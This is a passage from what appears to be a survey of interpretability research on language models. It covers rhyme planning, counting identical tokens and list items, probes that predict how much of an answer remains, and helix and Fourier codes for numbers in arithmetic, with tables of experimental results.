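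The best-known evidence on rhymes is Lindsey and colleagues' study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break after "grab it", before the model wrote the next line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The middle of the line changed along with the last word, which suggests that the model planned backward from the last word. In another test, the researchers suppressed the features for both words and added one for "green", which changed the predicted last word only when they did it at the line break.

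Lindsey and colleagues also added a feature for a chosen word in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. This is strong evidence that information at the line break can control the end of the line, but it doesn't show that Claude normally plans 70% of its rhymes. Jacopin (2026) notes in *Planning or Improvisation?* that Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems, either because their method missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

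### Rhyme experiments on open models

Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen3 models 985 first lines of couplets. The larger models completed the couplets with a rhyme more than half the time. The models often identified the rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom chose the words before it to lead up to it.

*What's the plan?* reports more positive results from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. It averages a model's vectors over lines that end in one rhyme, subtracts the average for another rhyme, and adds the difference at a single token in a new prompt. Adding the difference at the last word of the first line redirected the rhyme about as often as the models normally rhymed. The words before the rhyme could change too. In one example, Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" instead of "Soaring above where true joy will sing".

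The redirected rhymes are weak evidence of planning. A model that improvises also has to get the sound from the last word of the first line, so changing the vector there would change its rhymes too. The changes in the middle of the second line are more informative. They were measured by removing the first line and the last word of the second, then having the model fill the gap. Every model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the middle of the line already favoured that rhyme.

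Some of this effect could come from the poem's subject. After a first line about the night, a model may write about stars and moonlight, which makes "light" a likely ending even if it hasn't planned a rhyme. The vectors for a rhyme such as "-ight" may also encode some of the meaning of words like "night" and "bright".

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, reduced this problem by using pairs of first lines that differ only in a near-synonym at the end, such as "fright" and "fear". They first used linear probes to predict the model's eventual rhyme word. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models, the probes predicted it clearly better at the line break than at the first word of the second line. So information about the rhyme seems to collect at the line break instead of fading steadily with distance.

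They then copied vectors from a run on one line into a run on the other and checked which rhyme the model wrote. The table shows how often the model wrote the rhyme of the line the vectors came from when they replaced the vectors at every layer.

| Model | Vectors replaced at last word | Vectors replaced at line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
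| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma 3 27B relied on the line break. In this model, replacing the last word's vector worked in the early layers but stopped working around layer 30, just as replacing the line break's vector began to work. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carry most of the rhyme information from the last word to the line break. In the other models, probes could detect the rhyme at the line break, but the models kept using the last word.

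The experiment used only five pairs of lines, with 20 samples for each. In Gemma 3 27B, replacing the line break's vector at the best single layer worked 63% of the time on average, ranging from 40% to 90% across pairs. The prompts shown in the paper include the first three words of the second line, such as "and hoped that". The model couldn't change those words to suit a new rhyme, and Ma and Rui measured only the rhyme. Their result is therefore evidence of forward planning in Gemma 3 27B but doesn't test backward planning.

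### Jacopin's test on small models

Jacopin tried to reproduce the Claude result on four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. The first experiments each changed sparse features at a single token. This affected the rhyme word only when that token came right before it or, in one case, one token earlier. Even then, the new word became reasonably likely in only two of the seven combinations of model, features and rhyme.

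In another experiment, the prompt ended at the line break and the model had to write the whole next line. Adding a feature for "around" made Gemma 2 2B start the line with "around" in 703 of 720 samples. The feature had almost no effect on the last word of the line. The typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still rhymes with the original poem.

This also exposed a problem with measuring success. Lines ending in the new rhyme rose from 21 to 38, but some lines both began and ended with "around". When Jacopin left out every line in which "around" appeared before the last word, the number fell from 20 without the change to 4 with it. Any steering experiment that adds a word and then looks for that word or its rhymes could have the same problem.

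Jacopin's last experiment, which used no features, took two poems that differed only in the last word of the third line and copied the line break's vectors from one into the other at every layer. Gemma 2 2B then rhymed with the poem the vectors came from in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was changed, a difference small enough to be chance. The unchanged model rhymed with its own third line in 357 of the 1,260 lines, so several hundred lines should have switched if the copied vectors had carried a full plan for the rhyme.

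This is good evidence that Gemma 2 2B doesn't keep a usable plan at the line break. Jacopin ran this experiment only on that model because Llama 3.2 1B rhymed too rarely in poems of this form.

### How scale and method could explain the disagreement

Some of the disagreement disappears when the results are compared by model size. Ma and Rui also found almost no effect at the line break in small models, which fits Jacopin's result. Hanna and Ameisen's results suggest that planning becomes stronger as models grow. Anthropic hasn't published the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku, but Jacopin estimates that it is hundreds of times the size of the small models. Planning at the line break might require a larger model.

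Size alone can't explain the effect, since Llama 3.1 70B is much larger than Gemma 3 27B and showed almost none. Tokenisation might contribute, but it isn't enough either. Gemma treats a comma and a line break as two tokens, while Qwen and Llama combine them, yet the smaller Gemma models also split them and showed no effect. The remaining possible explanations are differences in training or architecture, which none of these experiments isolated.

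The methods also test different things. Lindsey and colleagues started from a completed line and traced which features contributed to its last word. Jacopin searched for features whose output favours rhyming words. Such features are likely to affect the next token, so a failure with them is only weak evidence against a plan in another form. The copied vectors avoid this problem because they contain whatever the model stored at the line break, including anything the features miss.

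Replacing the line break's vectors with copied ones leaves the original rhyme word in the text, where later attention heads can still read it. A model might have a plan at the line break but also check the rhyme word directly, and it could follow the word when the two conflict. The near-zero results therefore show that the line break doesn't control the rhyme under these conditions, but they don't rule out a weaker role. Adding a strong feature, by contrast, may create a plan that the model wouldn't have made on its own.

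The strength of an intervention also varies between models. When Jacopin repeated the method from *What's the plan?* on three models, the average difference between rhymes had a length of 4.0 in Llama's 1-billion-parameter model and 116.1 in Gemma 2 2B. Multiplying both by 1.5 doesn't make them equally strong, so a fair comparison would have to relate each change to the normal size of that model's vectors.

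The most useful next experiment would copy line-break vectors between closely matched poems, in both Claude and many open models, using far more than five pairs. It should let each model write the whole second line and measure both the rhyme and the words before it.

The same experiment could test whether a model counts syllables. In a ten-syllable line, ending on "rabbit" leaves eight syllables to fill, and ending on "green" leaves nine. If the model tracks the count and plans its last word, changing the planned word from "rabbit" to "green" should make it write one more syllable before that word.

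## Tokens: repeated symbols and the length still to come

Most models lose count of a row of identical letters within a hundred items, and the best do so after about 600. Yet tokens should be the easiest units to count, because a model receives them directly and doesn't need to know anything about spelling or sound.

### An address is not a count

A transformer layer without position information can't count, because attention takes averages. As Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues point out in *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024), such a layer would give the same output for a sequence and for two copies of it in a row.

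Models therefore get information about each token's position. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding. Llama and Qwen rotate the query and key vectors by an angle that grows with position, so the attention between two tokens depends on how far apart they are.

An address counts everything that came before, whatever it was. Take this sequence:

a a b b a c c d a

The last token has address 9, but it is only the fourth "a". To get 4, the model has to select only the a's. In a list of only a's, the address and the count differ only by the length of the instructions before the list, so a model could use the address and appear to count.

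Venkatesh found errors that look like reading off the length of a list instead of counting the target word. Qwen2.5-3B correctly counted ten repetitions of "apple", but still reported ten apples when "banana" replaced one in the middle of the list. The 7-billion-parameter version reported eight instead of nine, so reading off the length can't be the only problem. Both models detected a single banana only when it was near the end of the list.

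In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) tested six open models on mixed sequences like the one above. Probes could read the number of target items and the total length along nearly perpendicular directions, so the models represent a selected count separately from the address. But when the models had to answer immediately, they were right only 10% to 48% of the time, even at counts they handled reliably in lists of identical items.

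### When a transformer can count exactly

Yehudai and colleagues ask how large a transformer must be to report how often the last token has occurred. Suppose the vocabulary has *m* different tokens and each vector has *d* dimensions. If *d* is at least *m*, every token can have a dimension to itself. With four dimensions for a, b, c and d, the nine vectors in the sequence above add up to

(4, 2, 2, 1)

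which is a complete tally. Yehudai and colleagues prove that, for any given sequence length, one layer with a single attention head and an MLP of width *d* can then produce the exact count.

If the vocabulary size *m* is larger than *d*, the vectors have to overlap. For example, three tokens in two dimensions could have vectors 120° apart, so that a + b + c = 0. Four a's, two b's and two c's then add up to the same vector as two a's. Once *m* is at least 2*d*, the method's worst-case error grows at least in proportion to the square root of the sequence length.

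A second method needs far fewer dimensions. The last token attends only to copies of itself, so if there are *c* of them, each gets 1/*c* of the attention. The MLP inverts this share to recover the count. Neighbouring counts get harder to tell apart as they grow, as in Shaffy and colleagues' space-counting model, so the MLP's width must grow in proportion to sequence length.

Yehudai and colleagues also prove a limit for transformers with *L* layers and *H* heads per layer. They assume that no embedding is longer than *R*, and that *K*<sub>1</sub> and *K*<sub>2</sub> cap how much the attention values and the MLPs can magnify a difference. Some sequence of *N* + 1 tokens then produces an error of at least

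*N*/2 − (*H K*<sub>1</sub> *K*<sub>2</sub>)<sup>*L*</sup> *R* / (*m*<sup>1/*d*</sup> − 1)

The proof uses the two tokens whose embeddings are closest together. One sequence has *N* copies of the first token and the other has *N* copies of the second, and both end with the first. The correct answers differ by *N*, but the inputs are so similar that a network with limited weights can't give answers that far apart.

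This limit is too loose to be informative for a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B. With 4,096 dimensions and about 128,000 tokens, *m*<sup>1/*d*</sup> − 1 is roughly 0.003, so the second term is multiplied by about 350. The model also has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers. Even if *K*<sub>1</sub> and *K*<sub>2</sub> are both 1, the second term is so large that the formula rules out nothing at any practical length.

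Yehudai and colleagues trained small transformers with 16, 32 or 64 dimensions on vocabularies of 16 to 512 tokens. In the abstract, they describe a strict drop in performance where the vocabulary outgrows the dimension, but they also report that errors rose steadily as the vocabulary grew and that larger dimensions delayed the increase. Models trained on sequences of 50 tokens failed as soon as the test sequences were longer.

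Overlap between many different tokens can't be the main obstacle when a list repeats a single symbol. Models fail at that too.

### How far models can count identical symbols

In May 2026, Dai and Fan introduced a measure called Stable Counting Capacity in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*. They showed models a sequence such as "a, a, a, a", asked how many a's it contained and told them to return only a number. The models couldn't use tools.

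The test starts at a length *L* of 32. It draws 16 random lengths between 0.8*L* and 1.2*L*, and computes the average error relative to *L*:

(1/16) Σ<sub>k</sub> |*x̂<sub>k</sub>* − *x<sub>k</sub>*| / *L*

where *x<sub>k</sub>* is the true count and *x̂<sub>k</sub>* the model's answer. If the result is below 0.05, the model passes and *L* increases. After a failure, the test searches between the longest length passed and the shortest one failed. Dai and Fan ran it on 126 model variants, and every one failed far below the length of text it could accept.

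A 5% allowance is generous for a test of exact counting. At a length of 100, a model could be off by four every time and still pass. The revised paper, from November, uses a measure that gives no credit for near misses. Each model is tested with one question at each length, starting from 1. Dai and Fan define its counting capacity as the boundary that best separates lengths where it is usually right from lengths where it is usually wrong. They measured this for 205 models, many of them with reasoning both off and on. The median was 50 items and the maximum was 627.

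| Model | Capacity, reasoning off | Capacity, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 580 | 627 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | 622 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92 | 89 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 445 | 404 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 102 | 107 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 12 | at least 70 |

Newer models are not reliably better. Claude's capacity fell from about 620 in Opus 4.6 to about 157 in Opus 4.7. The median capacity rose from 27 for models released in 2024 to 56 for those released in 2026, but the typical context window grew from 128,000 tokens to a million over the same period. Repeated scans of one model can differ by 20% to 30%, so small gaps in the table are not meaningful.

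Reasoning had no effect on the median across 77 matched pairs. This is surprising because written reasoning greatly improved the counting of records hidden in text in Shan and colleagues' experiments. Dai and Fan suggest that the difference comes from the items being counted. A model that has written "37" next to a distinctive record can find its place again, but in a row of identical a's nothing shows which one was the thirty-seventh.

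The separator matters for some models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 370 when the a's were separated by commas, but only 42 when they were separated by section signs. But across 16 models and 11 formats, differences between models accounted for 77% of the variation in capacity (on a logarithmic scale), and differences between formats accounted for about 6%.

The wrong answers have a pattern too. Past its boundary, Gemini 3.7 Flash made 47 mistakes in one scan, and 32 of them were exactly 100 too low. When asked only for the last digit, it was right in 233 of 240 trials. Gemini reasons before it answers, so it may have dropped a hundred in its written working. But Gemma 4 26B answers immediately, and its most common mistake was an answer exactly ten too low. The tens and the units may go wrong separately, since a count that only became less precise wouldn't produce such errors.

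### Are the models counting on fingers?

In the May paper, Dai and Fan concluded that models count with "a finite number of count-like internal states, analogous to counting on fingers", and guess once they have used them all. Their main evidence from model internals came from Gemma 3 27B, which made its first mistake at 27 items. A projection of the model's vectors onto one direction rose linearly with the count up to that point, after which the linear relationship disappeared.

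The November results fit this picture less well. In 284 of 296 measurements, the model gave at least one exact answer beyond its first mistake. When Dai and Fan pooled repeated scans, accuracy typically fell from 80% to 20% over a stretch about a tenth as long as the capacity, which is steep but not a sudden stop. Past the boundary, a weakened count was still readable in the early layers of six open models. A fixed supply of fingers doesn't explain why changing a separator can remove most of a model's capacity, unless each format has its own supply.

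Dai and Fan hypothesize that counting identical items measures how well a model can keep track of a quantity that changes at every step and is never recorded in the text. They call this task modeling. Across 24 models, counting capacity correlated with the length of tasks a model can complete, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR, even after adjusting for general ability (a partial correlation of 0.74). They acknowledge that they haven't shown counting to be necessary or sufficient for long tasks.

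### Crowding at high counts

In *Count Me If You Can*, Bai and Mehrotra studied why two models with about 30 billion parameters get worse at counting as the numbers grow. A linear read-out could still recover the count when the model's answer was wrong, but the average vectors for neighbouring high counts were three to six times closer together than those for neighbouring low counts.

Neighbouring counts are harder to tell apart when their average vectors are closer together. For example, suppose that individual vectors scatter around their average with a standard deviation of *σ*. If the averages for two neighbouring low counts are 4*σ* apart, choosing the nearer average gives the wrong count about 2% of the time. If the averages for two neighbouring high counts are only *σ* apart, the error rate is 31%.

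R² hardly penalises small errors, so a count can be "linearly recoverable" despite such crowding even if the probe's estimate is not exact. On Dai and Fan's mixed sequences, a probe came within one of the true count more often than the model gave the exact answer, but the probe was exact more often than the model in only three of six models. Part of the apparent gap between what models represent and what they answer therefore comes from judging probes more leniently than answers.

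A blurred count explains only part of the errors, though. Bai and Mehrotra also suppressed some of the late MLPs, which raised accuracy on high counts by up to 20% and preserved it on low ones. If the count had already been too blurred to read, suppressing a component couldn't have restored it. This is better evidence that late layers interfere than exists for letter counts, where nobody has shown that removing the suspected components restores right answers.

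The result doesn't hold for every model. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), switching off or partly reversing the output of late MLPs fixed 20% to 25% of the failures in two Qwen models, but only about 5% in Gemma 27B. Both families did much worse on odd-length lists than on even-length ones. Crowding doesn't predict this difference, since 23 is no more crowded than 22 or 24. Forcing the models to enumerate the items removed the problem in Qwen, Gemma and OLMo. *The Unembedding Bottleneck* also describes readable but misreported counts among single digits, where there should be little crowding.

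### Where the count is built and carried

A model could count the items in a list as it reads them, or add them up when it reaches the question. *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Hasani, Izadi et al., 2025) tested which of these happens, using lists of one to nine fruits, mainly in Qwen2.5 7B.

They first put the question after the list and zeroed the activations for parts of the prompt. Zeroing the list lowered the probability of the right answer by 0.73 on average, while zeroing the question lowered it by only 0.03. Zeroing just the last item lowered it by 0.95. So most of the information the model needs is already in the list's activations before it processes the question, and the last item is especially important.

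Hasani and colleagues used a method they call CountScope to read the count from a single item. They copied the item's vector into a short prompt with one placeholder item and a counting question. When the list repeated one fruit, the vector from the third item made the model answer "3", the vector from the fourth made it answer "4", and so on. The matching number had a probability of at least 0.94 for the first seven items and 0.84 for the last two.

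The method worked much less well with nine different fruits. The matching number had a probability of 0.57 at the fifth item and 0.05 at the eighth. Yet Qwen made no mistakes when asked for the total number of items in such lists. Either Qwen counts varied lists differently, or CountScope doesn't detect the count when the items differ.

In a list of identical fruits, the item's number is also its address, so these results alone don't show that the model counts. Another experiment separates the two. Hasani and colleagues took the vectors of the last *k* items in one list and put them in place of the first *k* items in another. If the model relies on addresses, the next item should still carry the number *k* + 1. If it continues from the count it finds, the final answer should be

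*N*<sub>source</sub> + *N*<sub>target</sub> − *k*

For example, moving the last two items of a five-item list to the start of a four-item list should give a count of 5 + 4 − 2 = 7. When the question came first, Qwen gave the predicted answer an average probability of 0.82 for *k* = 2 and 1.00 for *k* = 3. The addresses in the second list hadn't changed, so the model must have continued from the transplanted count.

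The prediction failed in other conditions. Moving a single item lowered the probability of Qwen's original answer from 1.00 to 0.54, but the probability of the predicted answer stayed at 0.00, so the change disturbed the count without transferring it. When the question came after the list, the probability of the predicted answer never exceeded 0.23 when both items and commas were replaced. Models may keep a less definite count when the list comes before the instruction to count.

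Commas also carry some of the count. The supplement to *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models* reports that, with the question first, Llama 3 counted 94% of single-fruit lists correctly with ordinary commas and 25% with none. Qwen managed without commas but fell from 92% to 8% when other separators replaced some of them. A model that partly counts separators would make such mistakes.

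Dai and Fan's transplants suggest that the same mechanism can work over longer stretches than the nine-item lists. They replaced the vectors of the last eight to twelve items in a longer sequence with those from a sequence of another length, then let the model continue. With gpt-oss-20b, the count continued exactly from the transplanted number in 10 of 13 trials. This happened in 7 of 18 trials with the larger gpt-oss-120b and in 9 of 20 with Gemma 4 26B.

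gpt-oss-20b has 24 layers but counts past 30 without written reasoning, so it can't need another layer for each item. Its layers must handle several items at once, perhaps by combining rough totals from attention, as Claude does with characters in a line. Hasani and colleagues did find that small counts become distinguishable in earlier layers than large ones, and they argue that depth limits how far a model can count.

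### Predicting how long an answer will be

So far, the items to be counted were all in the prompt. A model writing an answer could also track something that doesn't exist yet, the number of tokens still to come. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, looked for this number in Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3 7B and Mistral 7B. If an answer has *T* tokens in total, the number remaining after token *t* is

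*r<sub>t</sub>* = *T* − *t*

They trained two linear probes. The first predicts *T* from the vector at the last token of the prompt. Subtracting one for every token written turns this prediction into a countdown. The second makes a new prediction of *r<sub>t</sub>* from the vector at each token of the answer, so its estimate can go up as well as down.

Merzouk and colleagues use a statistical baseline that always guesses the median, which has the smallest average absolute error of any constant guess. If the true values are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 200, for instance, guessing the median of 30 is off by 42 on average, while guessing the mean of 60 is off by 56. They calculated the median from the test data, which gives the baseline a small advantage. A probe that beats the baseline must be using something beyond the typical length of answers in that dataset.

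Two of the seven datasets are synthetic. In Count, the model counts up to a number between 0 and 300, and in Countdown it counts down from a number in that range. The others contain school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro), long reasoning problems (OpenThoughts) and trivia. The table shows the error for Llama, in tokens, averaged over every token of the answers.

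| Dataset | Median | Countdown from prompt | Probe at each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 117.8 | 29.8 | 34.4 |
| Countdown | 117.8 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| GSM8K | 70.2 | 44.0 | 36.6 |
| MATH | 151.2 | 123.3 | 109.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 172.5 | 123.3 | 123.6 |
| OpenThoughts | 187.8 | 129.1 | 131.5 |
| TriviaQA | 61.1 | 60.9 | 50.1 |

The probe at each token beat the median in all 20 combinations of model and dataset, and it beat the countdown by more than one token in 13 of them.

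At the end of the prompt, the first probe's error on GSM8K was 42.3 tokens, compared with 58.7 for always predicting the median length. No predictor could have reached zero error, because the model samples its words at random. When Merzouk and colleagues had Llama answer each question ten times, the answers' lengths typically differed from that question's median by 30 to 35 tokens. A regression that used only the length and words of the prompt had an error of 50.5 tokens, so about half of the probe's advantage over the median can be achieved without looking inside the model.

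The natural-language results cover only answers that ended within 1,024 tokens. This limit excluded the longest 31% of Llama's test answers on OpenThoughts.

### Why the probes transfer in one direction

Merzouk and colleagues also tested each probe on datasets it hadn't been trained on. Probes trained on natural language beat the new dataset's median in 29 of 44 cases. Probes trained on counting exercises did so in only 2 of 28, both when trained on Count and tested on Countdown. They failed in all 22 tests on natural language.

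Merzouk and colleagues suggest that a single feature of the prompt determines the length in the synthetic data, so a probe can use any direction that correlates with that feature. Natural answers vary in so many ways that a probe needs a more general direction.

Llama's Countdown probe had probably learned to read the current number and not the remaining length. When a model counts down and has just written "57", it has 57 numbers left to write (down to 0), so a probe can get the remaining length from the last number alone. In Count, the numbers rise as the remaining length falls, so a probe that used this shortcut would predict more tokens when fewer remain. If each number takes two tokens, it would be off by about 200 tokens on average. Llama's Countdown probe was off by 184 on Count, much worse than the median's 118.

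The asymmetry also has simpler explanations. The synthetic training sets have 301 examples each, while the natural ones have between 800 and 10,000. The synthetic test sets use the same 301 target numbers as the training sets, so the probes' good scores on their own dataset don't show that they can handle numbers they weren't trained on.

Transfer from natural language was also often modest. Llama's OpenThoughts probe had an error of 100 tokens on Count, compared with 118 for the median baseline and 35 for a probe trained on Count itself. The two kinds of text therefore do not share a precise count.

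### A token count or a sense of structure?

The probe might detect a token count or how far the answer has progressed, such as whether the model is still setting up an equation or already stating the result. Either would predict the remaining length.

The probe's error of 37 tokens, on GSM8K answers that average about 227, is too large for a count as precise as Claude's count of the characters in a line. The countdown, which uses only the estimate at the end of the prompt and the number of tokens written so far, accounts for 26 of the 34 tokens by which the probe beats the median. The probe could therefore get much of its accuracy from an expected length and the current position, without new information from the answer. On TriviaQA, however, the countdown is no better than the median and the probe is clearly better, so there the vectors must contain something about the progress of the answer.

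In Merzouk and colleagues' most striking result, the estimated number of tokens remaining in Qwen3-4B's answers to GSM8K problems rose by 73 on average at the word "Wait", while at comparable positions it fell by about one. Reasoning models often write "Wait" when they notice a mistake. The rise looks like a revised estimate, because a model that has just found an error has more to write. But "Wait" also tends to come before long continuations in the training data, so the probe may simply have learned to add tokens whenever the word appears. The absolute estimates were also poor. In the paper's example, the estimate jumped from 71 to 277 when about 800 tokens remained. The split-half test used on the log-in transcripts could show whether a second probe makes the same mistake.

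Steering gives some evidence that the probe's direction affects the model. Adding it at layer 24 of Llama changed the average length of the model's GSM8K answers from 227 tokens to between 155 and 283, depending on the sign and strength. Merzouk and colleagues chose that layer and range after trying others, and at layer 8, weak steering towards longer answers made them shorter. They didn't compare the effect with random directions or check whether the steered answers were still correct. They also point out that the model may not use this direction when it isn't steered.

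Changing the tokenisation could separate the two explanations. Suppose an answer has 200 tokens, and an experimenter splits the words in its first half into smaller pieces, turning 100 tokens into 150. The text is the same, and at the end of the first half 100 tokens still remain. A probe that subtracts the tokens written from an expected total of 200 would now predict 50. A probe that responds to the structure of the answer should still predict about 100, provided the unusual splits don't disturb the model too much.

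Experimenters could test whether a structural estimate is in tokens by training the probe on English answers and running it on the same solutions in a language that needs twice as many tokens. If the model represents the number of tokens left, the estimates should double. If it represents the number of steps left, and the probe has only learned how many tokens a step usually takes in English, the estimates should stay about the same.

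## What narrow counting tasks show about numerical reasoning

To count the characters in a line or the items in a list, a model has to work out a quantity that the text doesn't state, whereas arithmetic starts from written numbers such as "57". Language models represent both counts and written numbers along curves, but this similarity alone doesn't show that counting and arithmetic share a mechanism.

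### Waves and a helix

Llama 3's tokeniser has a single token for every integer from 0 to 999. Researchers can put these tokens' embeddings in numerical order and use a Fourier transform to look for repeating patterns. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) found such patterns in many models, with periods of 2, 5 and 10. A pattern with period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones, and one with period 10 repeats each time the last digit does.

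Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined these waves with a straight line. They modelled the vector for a number *a* as

*h<sub>a</sub>* = *C* *B*(*a*)

where *C* is a fitted matrix and *B*(*a*) contains *a* itself plus cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line and one wave make an ordinary helix, so they call the whole shape a generalised helix.

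They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. To test whether the models use the helix, they ran a prompt with the wrong first number, replaced that number's vector with the helix's approximation of the right number's vector, and measured how much the score of the right answer rose. The table compares this with using the right number's original vector or its nine strongest PCA directions.

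| Task | Original vector | Helix | Nine PCA directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| *a* − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| *a* ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| *a* × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| Solve *x* − *a* = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

For addition and subtraction, the helix preserves most of the information the model uses. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result. On the last three tasks, the helix does worse than plain PCA. The number vectors must contain other information that multiplication and division depend on.

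### Addition as rotation

On a circle with period *T*, each number has an angle, and adding two numbers means adding their angles. This is how the sum 27 + 35 = 62 works on the four circles:

| Period | Position of 27 | Position of 35 | Position of the sum | Angle between 62 and 63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 180° |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 72° |
| 10 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 36° |
| 100 | 27 | 35 | 62 | 3.6° |

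The circle with period 100 could give the answer alone, but 62 and 63 are so close together on it that a little noise would confuse them. Circles with shorter periods separate neighbouring numbers, as the ripples do in Claude's character count.

Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that all three models add in this way, which they call the Clock algorithm after earlier work on small transformers. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the two helices to the last token. The MLPs of layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. Building it requires products of the two inputs, because

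cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

Models differ in how much they depend on these waves. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas et al., 2026) looked for the directions that control a model's answer to a sum. The 11 directions closest to pure waves accounted for 84% of the full effect in Llama 3.1 8B, but 23% in Gemma 4 12B.

A wave can also be present without being useful. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined. The peaks appear even in a list of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people like round numbers. The researchers also trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of network, on the same text. The LSTM had the stronger wave at period 10, yet a linear probe predicted the last digit from its embeddings no better than chance. With the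 transformer's embeddings, the probe scored 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

A simplified version of the proof shows how this can happen. Suppose a number with *m* tens and last digit *r* sits at the point *r* + *Bm* on a line. The strength of the period-10 pattern doesn't depend on *B*. If *B* is 0, every number that ends in 7 sits at 7. If *B* is 1, 17 and 8 both sit at 8, so the last digit can't be read from the position.

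### Knowing how big a number is

A model could also represent a number's size along a single direction. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) fitted ridge-regression probes to predict the logarithm of a number. They used numbers of two to nine digits, some in ordinary notation and some in scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10². On Mistral 7B, a single probe for both notations had an R² above 0.998 and a median error of about 2.3%.

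On real scientific papers, the median error was 19% and the R² was only 0.51. The low error on the artificial prompts also depended on training with both notations. A probe trained on ordinary decimals had an R² of 0.56 on scientific notation, and the reverse test gave 0.34. So one direction works for both notations, but training a probe on only one of them doesn't find it.

Yuchi and colleagues asked language models which of two numbers was larger. When the numbers were in different notations, seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters got only 50% to 70% right, although models compared numbers in the same notation perfectly. A probe that read the answer from the vector at the end of the prompt was right 94% to 99% of the time. The much larger GPT-4.1 answered 94% of the mixed-notation questions correctly.

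Part of this gap arises because the probes were trained on 8,000 pairs, while each model was given one example. Llama 2 always picked whichever position had held the right answer in that example, so its score of 51% is weak evidence of how well it grasps numbers. All the models improved with more examples. But when the two numbers were very close, the small models still did about as well as chance, while GPT-4.1 and its smaller version got 75% to 85% right. In the paper's opening example, 5.7 × 10² against 580, the numbers differ by 1.8%, which is less than the magnitude probe's typical error.

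Fine-tuning on such comparisons raised average accuracy from 57.3% to 91.6%, and training the model together with a probe for the right answer raised it to 94.8%. Yuchi and colleagues conclude that better internal knowledge leads to better answers. That goes a little far, because the extra training rewarded the model for encoding the answer to the comparison near its last layers, which is almost the task itself. Rewarding it for representing the magnitudes better didn't help, perhaps because the magnitude probes were already so accurate on these prompts.

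### How the tokeniser changes the sum

Llama 3 encodes 578 as one token, while Gemma 2 uses three. To test what difference this makes, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, trained small transformers to add three-digit numbers and varied the tokenization of the question and the answer separately. They wrote all numbers backwards, units first, so that a model could compute each digit of the answer when it had to output it. The table shows the average accuracy of the five best versions of each model.

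| Numbers in the question | Answer | Exact answers | Digits of the answer that a probe could read beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate digits | Separate digits | 100% | Units |
| One token each | Separate digits | 98.6% | Units |
| Separate digits | One token | 98.9% | All three |
| One token each | One token | 85.3% | All three |

The probes clearly show that a model that writes one digit at a time also computes one digit at a time, however the question's numbers are split into tokens. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that accuracy also depends on how the answer is tokenized and hardly on how the question is. Their training curves fit that conclusion, but their accuracy figures fit it less well, because splitting the numbers in the question raised accuracy from 85.3% to 98.9% when the answer was a single token.

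Most text writes numbers with the largest place value first, so to write the first digit of 17 + 35, a model has to account for the carry from 7 + 5. Juan and colleagues found that Gemma 4, which writes digits one by one from the front, already has information about the next digit while writing the current one. Using pairs of numbers with the same first digit, they changed the model's representation of the number only along directions that don't affect the digit being written. The next digit then changed to match the other number in the pair in 77.6% of cases.

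The tokeniser also affects whether waves appear. Fu and colleagues trained models only on addition and found that the models developed circular codes when numbers took several tokens. When each number was one token, the result depended on the training algorithm. Two models can therefore differ in how they represent a total, or in whether a probe can read it before the model answers, because of their tokenisers rather than because one understands numbers better. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning and found that 69% compared models with different number tokens and did not report the difference.

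### The argument for a shared mechanism

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Models count with a curved code.
2. Models do arithmetic with a curved code.
3. So counting and arithmetic share a mechanism.

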